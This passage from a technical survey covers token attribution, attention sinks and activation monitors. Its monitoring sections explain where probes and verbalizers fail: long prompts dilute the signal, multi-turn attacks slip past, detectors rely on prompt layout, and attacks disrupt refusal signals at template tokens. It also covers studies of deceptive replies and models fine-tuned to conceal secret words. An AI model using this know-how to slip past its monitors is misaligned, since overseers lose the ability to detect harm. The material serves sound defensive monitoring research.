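The locations that remain are mostly accurate. In De Grandis and colleagues' own check, hiding the chosen element lowered the answer's average log-probability per token by 0.91 in a Qwen2.5 model, while a random mask lowered it by 0.23. But they had already used almost the same test to select the questions. A method that fails on repeated evidence could score well on this benchmark because most of the hard cases are missing.

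### Accepting any copy and hiding every copy

When several locations each state the fact, we can count a method as correct if it picks any of them. When Yuan and colleagues scored page search this way, the share of questions with a correct page ranked first rose by 13 to 24 percentage points among questions where another page also stated the fact.

In one case, GPT-4.1 cited a table and a passage that stated the same result, but the benchmark had marked only the table. Its precision was therefore 1/2 and its recall 1, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.67. Accepting the passage raised F1 to 1. Crediting copies also reversed 11% of the pairwise citation rankings across 65 competitive systems. One fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited only 1.5 to 2 sources per question on average, and systems scored higher on the original metric when they cited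 every marked copy.

To test whether an answer depends on a fact, we need to hide every block that states the fact. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a vision-language model check whether each candidate block stated the fact by itself. Hiding the blocks it accepted cut the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models, which closed 78% of the gap to hiding every annotated copy. Hiding every block that contained a key word or number lowered survival further, but it covered three times the area and changed 9.5% of the control answers, compared with 3.3% when hiding only the accepted blocks.

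We could test which copy the model used by keeping all the copies in the text, freezing the attention weights, and swapping the value vectors at one copy at a time.

### Planting evidence

If we put the evidence into the context ourselves, we know where every copy is, but the surrounding text also matters. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built sets with exactly two documents that supported different correct answers, and filled the remaining places with distractors. They measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a planted document above a distractor. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

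With 24 documents and off-topic distractors, a method that compared each document with the question and never examined the model scored close to 1.0, while leave-one-out scored 0.83. In sets of three documents with same-topic distractors that didn't contain an answer, that method scored only 0.44 to 0.48, while leave-one-out scored 0.88. A planted-evidence test with off-topic distractors can therefore favour a method that only detects the topic.

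In a test with redundant documents, Liu and colleagues measured what share of the planted answers appeared in the top-ranked documents, so it didn't matter which of two equivalent documents a method chose. Leave-one-out covered 79% of the answers, 14 points more than a random ranking. Replacing each document with neutral text of the same length, instead of deleting it, beat the random ranking by 13 points. The method of removal may therefore matter less for whole documents than for single words.

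The planted facts should also be new to the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses fictitious facts to study the related problem of tracing an output to training documents. Adding repeated documents and distractors with similar wording consistently made the attributions worse.

### A short protocol

We can start with an invented fact, such as the year a fictional bridge opened, and confirm that the model gives the answer with the planted text but not without it. The distractors should discuss similar bridges. We then keep the model's answer fixed and run these checks on many examples:

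| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plant one sentence | It ranks first | The method misses even simple evidence, perhaps because of sinks or irrelevant heads |
| Plant five reworded copies in different passages | A copy ranks first, and most of the top five are copies | Leave-one-out is cancelling the copies' scores, or attention is dispersed among them |
| Plant two sentences that the model needs together | Both rank near the top | The method tests pieces separately, or credits only the sentence that resembles the answer |
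| Change the punctuation around one planted sentence | The answer's probability and the passage's score barely change | If only the score changes, the method may be following delimiters |
| Remove the whole top-scored group | The answer's probability falls sharply | A copy remains, the model can infer the answer from other text, or the scores are wrong |
| Remove 50 random groups of the same size | Almost all have less effect than the top group | The drop may come from damage to the text |

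For the joint test, one sentence could say that the bridge opened in the year the mill closed, and the other could give that year. For the punctuation test, we might replace a full stop with a semicolon or a newline. We should compare scores for whole passages, because credit can reasonably move from one delimiter to another within a passage. If both the score and the answer's probability change, the new punctuation has affected the model, and we should try a different change. If only the score changes, a value swap at the delimiter can show whether it holds evidence or is an idle sink.

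The top-scored group must be large enough to include every planted copy, and the random groups should match it in length as well as number. All the groups should leave out the question and the instructions. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, a removal method gave the question 92% of the credit and the three context passages 8%, because the model could hardly produce the answer without the question.

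If removing the top group has no effect, we should remove all the planted text. If the answer then disappears, the method missed some of the evidence. If the answer remains, the fact is still available somewhere else and the test is invalid.

We should run the removal checks twice, once by deleting the text and once by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. If the top group beats the random groups under only one of these methods, the result is unresolved. Letting the model write a new answer after each removal also helps, because it can show whether the model has refused or started responding to the damaged text.

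## Choosing the token positions a monitor reads

Attribution explains an existing output. A monitor screens conversations for a threat, so its designers must choose which activations to read before they know where the evidence will be. A probe uses little enough compute to score every position, so the designers mainly have to decide how to combine the scores. An activation verbalizer, which describes an activation in ordinary language, is usually too slow to run at every position, so they have to pick a few.

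### How a probe turns many positions into one score

The simplest probe is a vector w with as many entries as an activation. Its score at position j is sⱼ = w · aⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation at that position in one chosen layer. Training adjusts w on labelled examples until texts with the property score higher than texts without it. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

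A monitor assigns T scores to a text of T tokens, then combines them into a single number to compare with a threshold. Researchers call this step pooling.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | The score at the final position |
| Mean | The average of all the scores |
| Maximum | The highest score |
| Softmax | A weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(sⱼ / φ) |
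| Attention | A weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(q · aⱼ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any window of, say, ten tokens |

In softmax pooling, a small temperature φ gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores, and a large one brings the result close to the mean. Attention pooling learns a second vector q, so a token can have a high score and still get little weight. These weights belong to the probe and are separate from the model's attention weights.

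A monitor scores each token in three invented 100-token texts. In the first, every token scores 0.5, a weak but steady signal. In the second, one token in the middle scores 8 and the others score 0. The third is harmless, but one misleading word scores 1.5.

| Pooling | Weak signal everywhere | One strong token | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
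| Maximum | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the mean detects the weak signal but misses the strong token. The maximum needs a threshold above 1.5 to avoid flagging the harmless text, so it detects the strong token but misses the weak signal. Softmax and rolling means detect both at a threshold of 0.2. But if we add 99,900 tokens that score 0 to the second text, its softmax score falls from 0.38 to 0.0004, while its highest ten-token mean stays at 0.8.

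The last-token row depends most on the model. In a real model, attention can carry evidence to the final position, so a last-token probe works if the evidence gets there in a form the probe can detect.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared these six kinds of pooling in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes were meant to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They then tested them on medical notes, requests to use tools, mental-health posts and other material unlike the training data.

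Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and last-token pooling did consistently poorly. Maximum pooling and rolling means came close to the best probes on one medical dataset, where McKenzie and colleagues suspect that a few specific words reveal the stakes. On other datasets, they argue, the label often depends on the whole conversation, and only attention, softmax and mean pooling use every token. This doesn't fully explain why last-token pooling did poorly, because the final position can also attend to every token. Another likely reason is that the model has little need to summarise the stakes to predict its next word, so it may never collect that information at the final position.

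The attention probe's average AUROC was above 0.91 (AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance here of ranking a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one). At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but used roughly a million times as much compute. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter.

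Their hand-written tests show how pooling can fail. A message about leaving by the emergency exit to collect a food delivery counted as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". In another message, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the milder words "research" and "purposes" had larger attention weights, so the probe missed the message. Placing a harmful request after a request for a holiday itinerary also lowered the score, as we would expect when harmless tokens take part of the weight.

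Last-token probes can work well on other tasks. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong intermediate answer in some of them. Before the first layer, a last-token probe was exactly at chance, because the final position held only its own token. One layer later, its AUROC had risen by about 0.4, because attention had already carried information about the error to the end of the prompt.

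The probes detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 at the best layer, with either last-token or mean pooling, but they were near chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. A monitor meant to predict what a model will do therefore needs training labels that record what models did, not only what the prompt contained.

### Long prompts and the probes in Gemini

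Pooling matters more as prompts grow. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and set the thresholds on other short prompts. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the team built the attack prompts in a similar way.

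One design, MultiMax, takes the maximum score over all positions for each of several scoring vectors, or heads, and adds up these maximums. Another computes the attention-weighted average score in every ten-token window and keeps the highest. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
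| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 |
| Rolling windows with attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |

The mean probe fails because averaging dilutes the evidence. A 100-token request makes up about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on the request barely move the average. The attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but most of the weight still goes to the hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that softmax weighting triggers too often on long prompts, but their results show no false alarms and most attacks missed.

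The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly. Suppose one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless 1,000-token prompt would then cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token one 59% of the time. A threshold chosen on short prompts can therefore be useless on long ones. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short harmless prompts and 82.1% on long ones.

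Rolling windows avoid dilution because only the ten tokens in a window share the weight. Averaging within the window makes the probe less sensitive to a single misleading word. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments, though two other designs did about as well overall. Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed most of its errors, but took 22 times as much compute.

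No probe in the table dealt well with attacks that develop over several turns. The mean did worst, although we might expect it to suit spread-out evidence. Each message in these conversations can look harmless, and only the combination reveals the intent, as with joint evidence. Averaging can add up weak signs of harm, but it can't combine separate facts unless the model has already combined them in some activation.

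A probe can leave the cases it is unsure about to a language model. Kramár and colleagues passed such cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

### Refusals that depend on chat-template tokens

For some decisions, the most useful positions are the chat-template tokens after the user's message, which can hold evidence from any part of it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families rely on these tokens when deciding to refuse a harmful request.

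Leong and colleagues first compared the attention at the final position for harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests, many heads moved attention away from the user's words and toward the template. To test whether the template supplied the information, they then used activation patching:

1. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.
2. They ran the model on both requests and saved its internal states.
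3. They ran the harmful request again, replacing the states at either the user's words or the template tokens with those from the harmless run.
4. They measured how much the probability of complying rose.

Replacing the states at the template tokens raised it more than replacing those at the user's words, so the signal that leads to a refusal passes largely through the template.

Part of this effect is unavoidable, because the template includes the final position, from which the model computes the first word of its reply. The finding is most informative for earlier layers and for the other template tokens, where a model could have kept relying on the user's words.

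Because the model depends on so few positions, it may fail to refuse if something disturbs the information stored there, even though the harmful words are still in the prompt. Probes trained to detect harmfulness showed that common attacks disturb the signal at these positions.

Leong and colleagues propose a remedy that reuses those probes. They found that probes trained at template positions could also recognise harmful content in the response as the model wrote it. When a probe detects harm, the system adjusts the model's activations to restore its tendency to refuse. This substantially reduced the success of attacks, and it means safety no longer depends on a single assessment before the first word of the response.

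An attack that disturbs the model's assessment may also mislead a monitor that reads only these template tokens. It is safer for the monitor to read some content tokens and the response as well.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also looks for signs of harm during the response. Partway through an answer, it inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, a linear boundary separated harmful from harmless text at the inserted tokens, and the separation improved as the response grew longer. At the last token the model had written, the activations for the two kinds of text overlapped too much for a useful boundary. So how well a last-token probe works can depend on which token comes last, and adding a few template tokens may make the same evidence readable.

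### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

A probe can detect only the property it was trained for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a short description of whatever an activation contains. It consists of a verbalizer model, which writes a paragraph about an activation h, and a reconstructor model, which produces an estimate ĥ of h from that paragraph alone.

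Training has two main stages. First, a teacher model writes an explanation of each input text. The verbalizer learns to produce that explanation from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the explanation. Then reinforcement learning replaces the teacher. The verbalizer writes several paragraphs for each activation, and each earns the reward

−|h − ĥ|²

which is higher when the reconstruction is closer. To earn a high reward, the verbalizer has to put useful information about the activation into words.

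The reward doesn't measure whether each statement in the paragraph is true, so a verbalizer could do well by guessing the nearby text and describing that. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by giving the same prompt to models that were each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. At positions with identical text, the verbalizer named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that guessing from the text can't explain.

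Each description is about 130 tokens long. Describing every position in a 143-token transcript takes about 18,600 tokens, while describing 5% of the positions takes about 900.

### Which positions give useful descriptions

Torrielli and colleagues described every position in transcripts from four datasets, producing 4,705,657 explanations. OpenPromptInjection hides an attacker's instruction in text that the model has to process. Tensor Trust contains attacks that people wrote to take control of a model guarding an access code. Liars' Bench contains honest and deceptive replies, and the fourth dataset uses the models with secret words. They studied four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, but only two of them on Liars' Bench, so there were 14 combinations of model and dataset.

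A separate language model read each explanation on its own and judged whether it was about the threat. Torrielli and colleagues then tried to predict which positions would give relevant explanations, using 13 signals that need only one ordinary run of the model. These signals include the model's uncertainty about the next token, how its heads spread their attention, and the size of its activations.

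A ranker that never runs the model had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. The two exceptions, both on Tensor Trust, were close. The ranker uses the speaker, the part of the conversation and the token's position within that part, and it learns from labelled transcripts which positions tend to give relevant explanations.

The next table shows the results when an auditor reads the 5% of positions that the structural ranker places highest. An audit succeeds if at least one explanation is relevant. The last column is the success rate divided by the success rate from reading every position.

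| Dataset | Positions with a relevant explanation | Success at 5%, relative to reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13–25% | 0.995 |
| Secret words | 16–30% | 0.958 |
| Tensor Trust | 68–86% | 1.000 |
| Liars' Bench | 1–2% | 0.813 |

The perfect score on Tensor Trust is little evidence of how well the ranker works, because choosing 5% of positions at random also scored 1.000. The judge rates most explanations on that dataset as relevant, including some from conversations without an attack, since a model that obeys its instruction to guard the code can satisfy the judge's question. Random choice scored 0.761 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.594 on the secret words, so the ranker made a difference on those two datasets.

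Even on OpenPromptInjection, a relevant explanation does not necessarily indicate an attack. The judge counted an explanation as relevant if it described an instruction embedded in the input. The system message contains the model's legitimate instructions, and 28% to 47% of its positions met this criterion. In every model, that rate was higher than inside the injected text, so some of the ranker's successes could have come from the system message. Explanations that explicitly named an attack were much rarer, at 5 to 181 out of roughly 110,000 per model, but at least 80% of them came from inside the injected text.

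The ranker also depends on where each dataset puts the threat. It learned from transcripts with the same layout as the test transcripts, but an attacker could put an instruction somewhere else. Its success shows that layout is a strong clue when it stays the same.

Liars' Bench is harder because the evidence is spread over the conversation. Whether a reply is deceptive can depend on the system message, earlier turns and whether the final answer agrees with them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the verbalizer produced a relevant explanation at 11.3% of positions in system messages and 0.4% of positions in user messages. Most of the relevant explanations came from conversations whose system message contained an instruction to lie. The verbalizer may therefore be better at describing an instruction to deceive than a lie the model tells without one.

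### How many positions to read

If a share r of positions gives relevant explanations, reading k positions at random finds at least one with probability of about

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

On OpenPromptInjection, r averaged 0.184 over the four models, and 5% of a typical transcript is seven positions. With these values, the formula gives 0.76, which matches the reported result for random choice. Reaching 95% would take 15 random positions. If only 1% of positions are relevant, as with one model on Liars' Bench, it would take about 300, more than many of the transcripts contain.

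A designer can therefore describe every position in a few sample transcripts, estimate r, and see whether careful selection is worth the effort. The budget should also allow for mistaken descriptions. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations instead of one, the structural ranker's relative success at 5% fell from 0.995 to 0.785 on OpenPromptInjection and from 0.958 to 0.568 on the secret words.

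### Why a good ranking can start with a useless token

Some signals ranked positions fairly well overall but put a useless token first. In 10 of the 14 combinations, relevant explanations were uncommon enough that the choice of position mattered. In seven of those 10, the best single signal's top-ranked position gave no relevant explanation in any transcript.

The definitions of the signals explain most of these failures. One signal measures how much of an activation's length comes from the few entries that are usually very large. It is highest at what Torrielli and colleagues call spike tokens, whose massive activations barely change between texts. Another signal identifies positions where the heads in a layer have similar attention patterns. These patterns are identical at the first token, because it can attend only to itself.

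AUROC can be high despite this problem. Suppose a transcript has 20 relevant positions and 80 irrelevant ones, and a ranking puts one irrelevant position first, then all the relevant ones. It orders 1,580 of the 1,600 relevant-irrelevant pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.99, but an auditor who reads only the top position gets a useless explanation.

The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-7B on the secret words. The signal based on large entries had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.796, and 54% of its top eight positions were relevant, but its top-ranked position never was. Combining it with a second signal moved the spike token down the ranking, and the top-ranked position was then relevant in 59% of transcripts. For Gemma-3-12B, the combined ranking's top position was relevant in only 1%. Anyone with a small budget should therefore check the top few positions directly and exclude the first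 token.

### Template tokens before the user's message

Tokens before the user's message can still be useful for finding out what fine-tuning has taught a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied the same four base models and 20 copies of each, fine-tuned to conceal different words.

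They ran the original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same neutral prompt and subtracted one activation from the other at each position:

activation in the fine-tuned copy − activation in the original

The subtraction removes much of what the two models share, and the verbalizer then describes what is left. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the secret word.

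The best positions came before the user's message. They were template tokens around the system message in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, and template tokens at the start of the user's turn in Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, the weakest of the four, the signal was concentrated at the word "a" in the system prompt. Positions inside the user's message had lower success rates, mostly below 30%, but they worked for more of the fine-tuned copies. The assistant's turn was the least informative.

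The activations at positions before the user's message don't depend on the message, so they can reveal a concealed word that fine-tuning put into the model, but not an attack in the message. This also explains why the verbalizer recovered a given word from them either almost always or almost never.

In a control comparison, the verbalizer usually named a copy's own secret word much more often than other copies' words, which supports most of the results. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which it mentioned for nearly every copy, so success on those two words is weak evidence.

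Broader changes in behaviour were harder to find. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three models in which fine-tuning on harmful advice in one area had caused wider misbehaviour. An automated auditor tried to work out what the training had done, and its conclusions were graded from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with the verbalizer's descriptions, 3.55 with an older method for studying activation differences, and 1.80 when the auditor could only question the models. Most of the verbalizer's descriptions began with the document's type and format, and the auditor often treated these repeated phrases as the main finding.

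After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct words on other fine-tuned copies, the Qwen verbalizer named the secret word in 35.8% of its descriptions of unfamiliar copies, up from 9.2%. The Gemma-3-12B verbalizer improved less, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Matching positions to the threat

The causal mask rules out some positions, and the nature of the evidence suggests which of the others to try first.

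| What the monitor should detect | Where to look | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A short harmful request in a long prompt | Every token of the message | A probe with rolling windows |
| A general property, such as high stakes | Every token of the conversation | A probe with mean, softmax or attention pooling |
| Whether the model is about to refuse | Template tokens after the message | A separate probe for each of those tokens |
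| An instruction hidden in a document | The document and the template tokens after it | A probe, or a few descriptions |
| Deception across several turns | The system message, each reply, and the template tokens before each reply | A larger number of descriptions, compared with each other |
| A concealed effect of fine-tuning | Fixed tokens before the message, then tokens inside it | Descriptions of the difference from the original model |

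Torrielli and colleagues recommend looking at the template tokens between the message and the reply, and near the end of the input. In their experiments, the template tokens were often among the most promising positions, but the best one varied between models. These positions are starting points, because models store information in different places. Both are available before the model starts to answer, so a monitor that reads them can block the response.

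Attention weights are a poor basis for choosing single positions to describe. Torrielli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which picking positions by attention weight worked no better than spacing them evenly. AgentWatcher instead uses attention to select long stretches of text for a second model, so it can succeed even when the most attended token contains nothing useful.

To test the chosen positions, we need harmless examples that resemble the threat. We can use documents with ordinary instructions in the same place to test for hidden instructions, and legitimate questions about security to test for cyberattacks. The harmless examples should be as long as the prompts the monitor will process in use, since Kramár and colleagues' thresholds failed mainly when prompts became longer. We should also move the threat to different parts of the prompt. If detection then fails, the monitor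 has learned the layout of the test set.

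## Changing the model to reduce attention sinks

Someone who trains a model, or can choose between models, may be able to reduce the sinks instead of correcting for them. There are four main ways to do this:

| Change | What is different | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Register tokens | The input includes extra learned tokens that stand for no text | Usually |
| Learned sink term | The softmax denominator has one extra term | Yes |
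| Gated attention | The model multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Prompt-dependent BOS | BOS attends to the whole prompt in one layer | No |

Researchers have judged these changes mainly by attention maps and task scores. Apparently no one has published a test of whether any of them makes token attribution more accurate in a language model. The closest evidence, from image models, is discouraging.

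### Register tokens

Large image models often turn a few patches of plain background into sinks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2 had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. A simple classifier could name the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time from one of these patches, compared with 17% from an ordinary patch. But a patch's position was harder to predict from the long vectors (23% accuracy compared with 42%). The model seemed to have replaced local detail in these patches with a summary of the whole image.

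Darcet and colleagues trained the models from scratch with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, for this purpose. Registers take part in attention like any other token, and the model discards them at the end. A single register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps. With registers, an algorithm that locates objects using the model's features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset with DINOv2, though it did slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP. These scores measure how well the features outline objects, not whether those objects determined the model's output.

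Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested something closer to that. DINOv2 describes an image through a class token, which attends to both patches and registers in the last layer. Lappe and Giese blocked its attention to one or the other. The patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one image, the attention map over the patches looked clean, but the output computed from those patches was essentially unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Other images showed smaller mismatches.

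The information in the registers must still have come from the patches in earlier layers. A map of the last layer doesn't show that transfer, just as it doesn't show the transfer from "superb" to the comma in the restaurant review.

Registers can also look idle when they are not. The longest register's activation was almost the same for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But Lappe and Giese point out that a few huge entries dominate this comparison. The model scales those entries down before attention, and the others can still differ between images. A value swap avoids this problem.

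Some registers do become idle sinks. Fesser and colleagues found that in a version of DINOv2 with registers, nearly all the sink attention had shifted to the registers. Most of these sinks had short value vectors, while a smaller group broadcast a substantial vector to many positions. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar division in image generators, where the registers with the longest activation vectors held the least information about the image.

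Models can also use registers without retraining. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) discusses register-like tokens in frozen models and cites evidence that these tokens' features work about as well as the class token for classifying images.

In a language model with a causal mask, the effect of a register would depend on where we put it. A register at the start of the prompt couldn't hold any information about the text and would act as a second BOS token, while one placed after the text could become a storage token.

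### A learned sink term

We can relax the rule that a head's attention weights sum to one by adding a learned number b to the softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(b) + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share contributes nothing to the output. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learn a separate b for each head. Setting b to zero gives a variant called Softmax-1. According to Su and colleagues, it reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, but changes of this kind require training from scratch.

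The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and an attribution tool should not rescale them. Rescaling would make a nearly idle head look fully active, as it does after we filter out BOS.

When the learned term acts as the attention sink in place of BOS, deleting BOS should disrupt the model less, so removal methods such as leave-one-out are less likely to give a high score to BOS, which holds no evidence.

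However, the model may still form sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that BOS sinks persist in GPT-OSS, especially in the middle layers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested a related design that adds learned keys belonging to no token. When heads had to share these keys, the sink moved back to the first token.

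We can also remove sinks by editing a trained model. Ran-Milo and colleagues greatly weakened them in GPT-2 by setting the query bias to zero. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward network adds to BOS, and the share of heads with a BOS sink fell from 85–100% to zero. These edits are useful for studying how sinks form, but they don't give heads another way to switch off. Such edits can also seriously damage the model, as Sun and colleagues found when they zeroed massive activations.

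### Gates on the attention output

A gate gives the head a direct way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output Y by a gate computed from the activation X at the same position:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

W is a learned matrix, the sigmoid function turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output, whichever tokens it attends to.

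Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model from scratch on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the average attention to the first token, the average size of the largest activation in each layer, and perplexity, where lower is better.

| Version | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
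| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Sinks became rare only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current position, and it could close almost completely. This is what we would expect if sinks mainly serve to turn heads off. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left nearly 30% of attention on the first token, so a model can have strong sinks without massive activations.

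With a separate gate for each entry, the score on the MMLU benchmark rose from 58.8 to 60.8. After the researchers extended a smaller model's context window, it scored 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without them at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context ability. Within the window used in training, the versions with and without gates performed almost equally. Su and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design, so these results are relevant to models already in use.

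Qiu and colleagues did not test attribution, and gating could make some attention methods worse. In an ordinary model, an idle head puts most of its weight on BOS, so its weights on words are tiny. A gated head can be silent while attending heavily to words. The gates averaged only 0.116 in the best version, while about 95% of attention went to tokens other than the first. Here is an invented example with two heads:

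| | Gate | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly silent head | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Active head | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average attention | – | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average of attention × gate | – | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Plain averaging ranks word A first, although word B gets more than three times as much weight as A once we include the gates. An attention method for a gated model should therefore multiply the attention weights by the gate. If each entry of the value vector has its own gate, we should apply the gates before measuring the vector's length.

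A word may also affect the output by helping to open the gate at a later position, even if the head copies nothing from that word. An attention map does not show this effect, and neither does a gradient method that treats the gate as a constant.

### Gating an image model

Fesser and colleagues found that gating can replace one kind of sink with another. They trained four versions of a large image model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. One version had gates like those of Qiu and colleagues. Another had a global pathway, which combines all the tokens into one vector g and adds a scaled copy of it at every position:

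g = π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + … + πₙuₙ

Here uⱼ is a learned transformation of token j's activation, and the weights πⱼ sum to one. A training penalty discouraged attention from sending the same vector everywhere, so that the model would use the pathway instead. In a small artificial task, the model kept broadcasting through attention until training included this penalty.

They counted a token as a sink in an attention head if at least 90% of positions gave it at least half of their attention in that head. They classed a sink as idle if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the usual length, and as broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times that length.

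| Version | Idle sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | All sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% |

Gating removed the idle sinks, but the total number of sinks rose more than eightfold. The version with the fewest sinks had the lowest accuracy and did worst on two tests of labelling image regions.

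These results are tentative because Fesser and colleagues trained each version only once, and the two with the global pathway also started from different settings. Under a stricter definition, the ordinary model had almost no idle sinks to remove, although gating still increased broadcast sinks.

The label "broadcast" is also less certain in a gated model. The count is based on the length of the value vector, but the gate acts later and may suppress that vector. With the gate closed, a sink can be idle even if its value vector is long, which is impossible in an ordinary head. Some of the 3.80 broadcast sinks may therefore contribute very little.

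The result may be the same in language models. Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token, so they would have missed any new sinks at full stops or other later positions. Their attention maps also show that gating made the final layer focus more strongly on individual tokens within the text. It is unknown whether those tokens are sinks, storage tokens or ordinary evidence.

A global pathway would also not appear on an attention map, because g doesn't belong to any token. An attribution method would have to include the weights πⱼ and trace g back to the tokens that formed it.

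### Making BOS depend on the prompt

*BOS Summary* leaves the sink in place and gives it something to store. The method lifts the causal mask for BOS in one layer while the model reads the prompt, so the attention output at BOS becomes

α₁₁v₁ + α₁₂v₂ + … + α₁ₙvₙ

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The mask stays the same for every other position and layer, and the model needs no retraining. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions.

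BOS became specific to the prompt. Matching its activation to the correct prompt out of 500 succeeded up to 68% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

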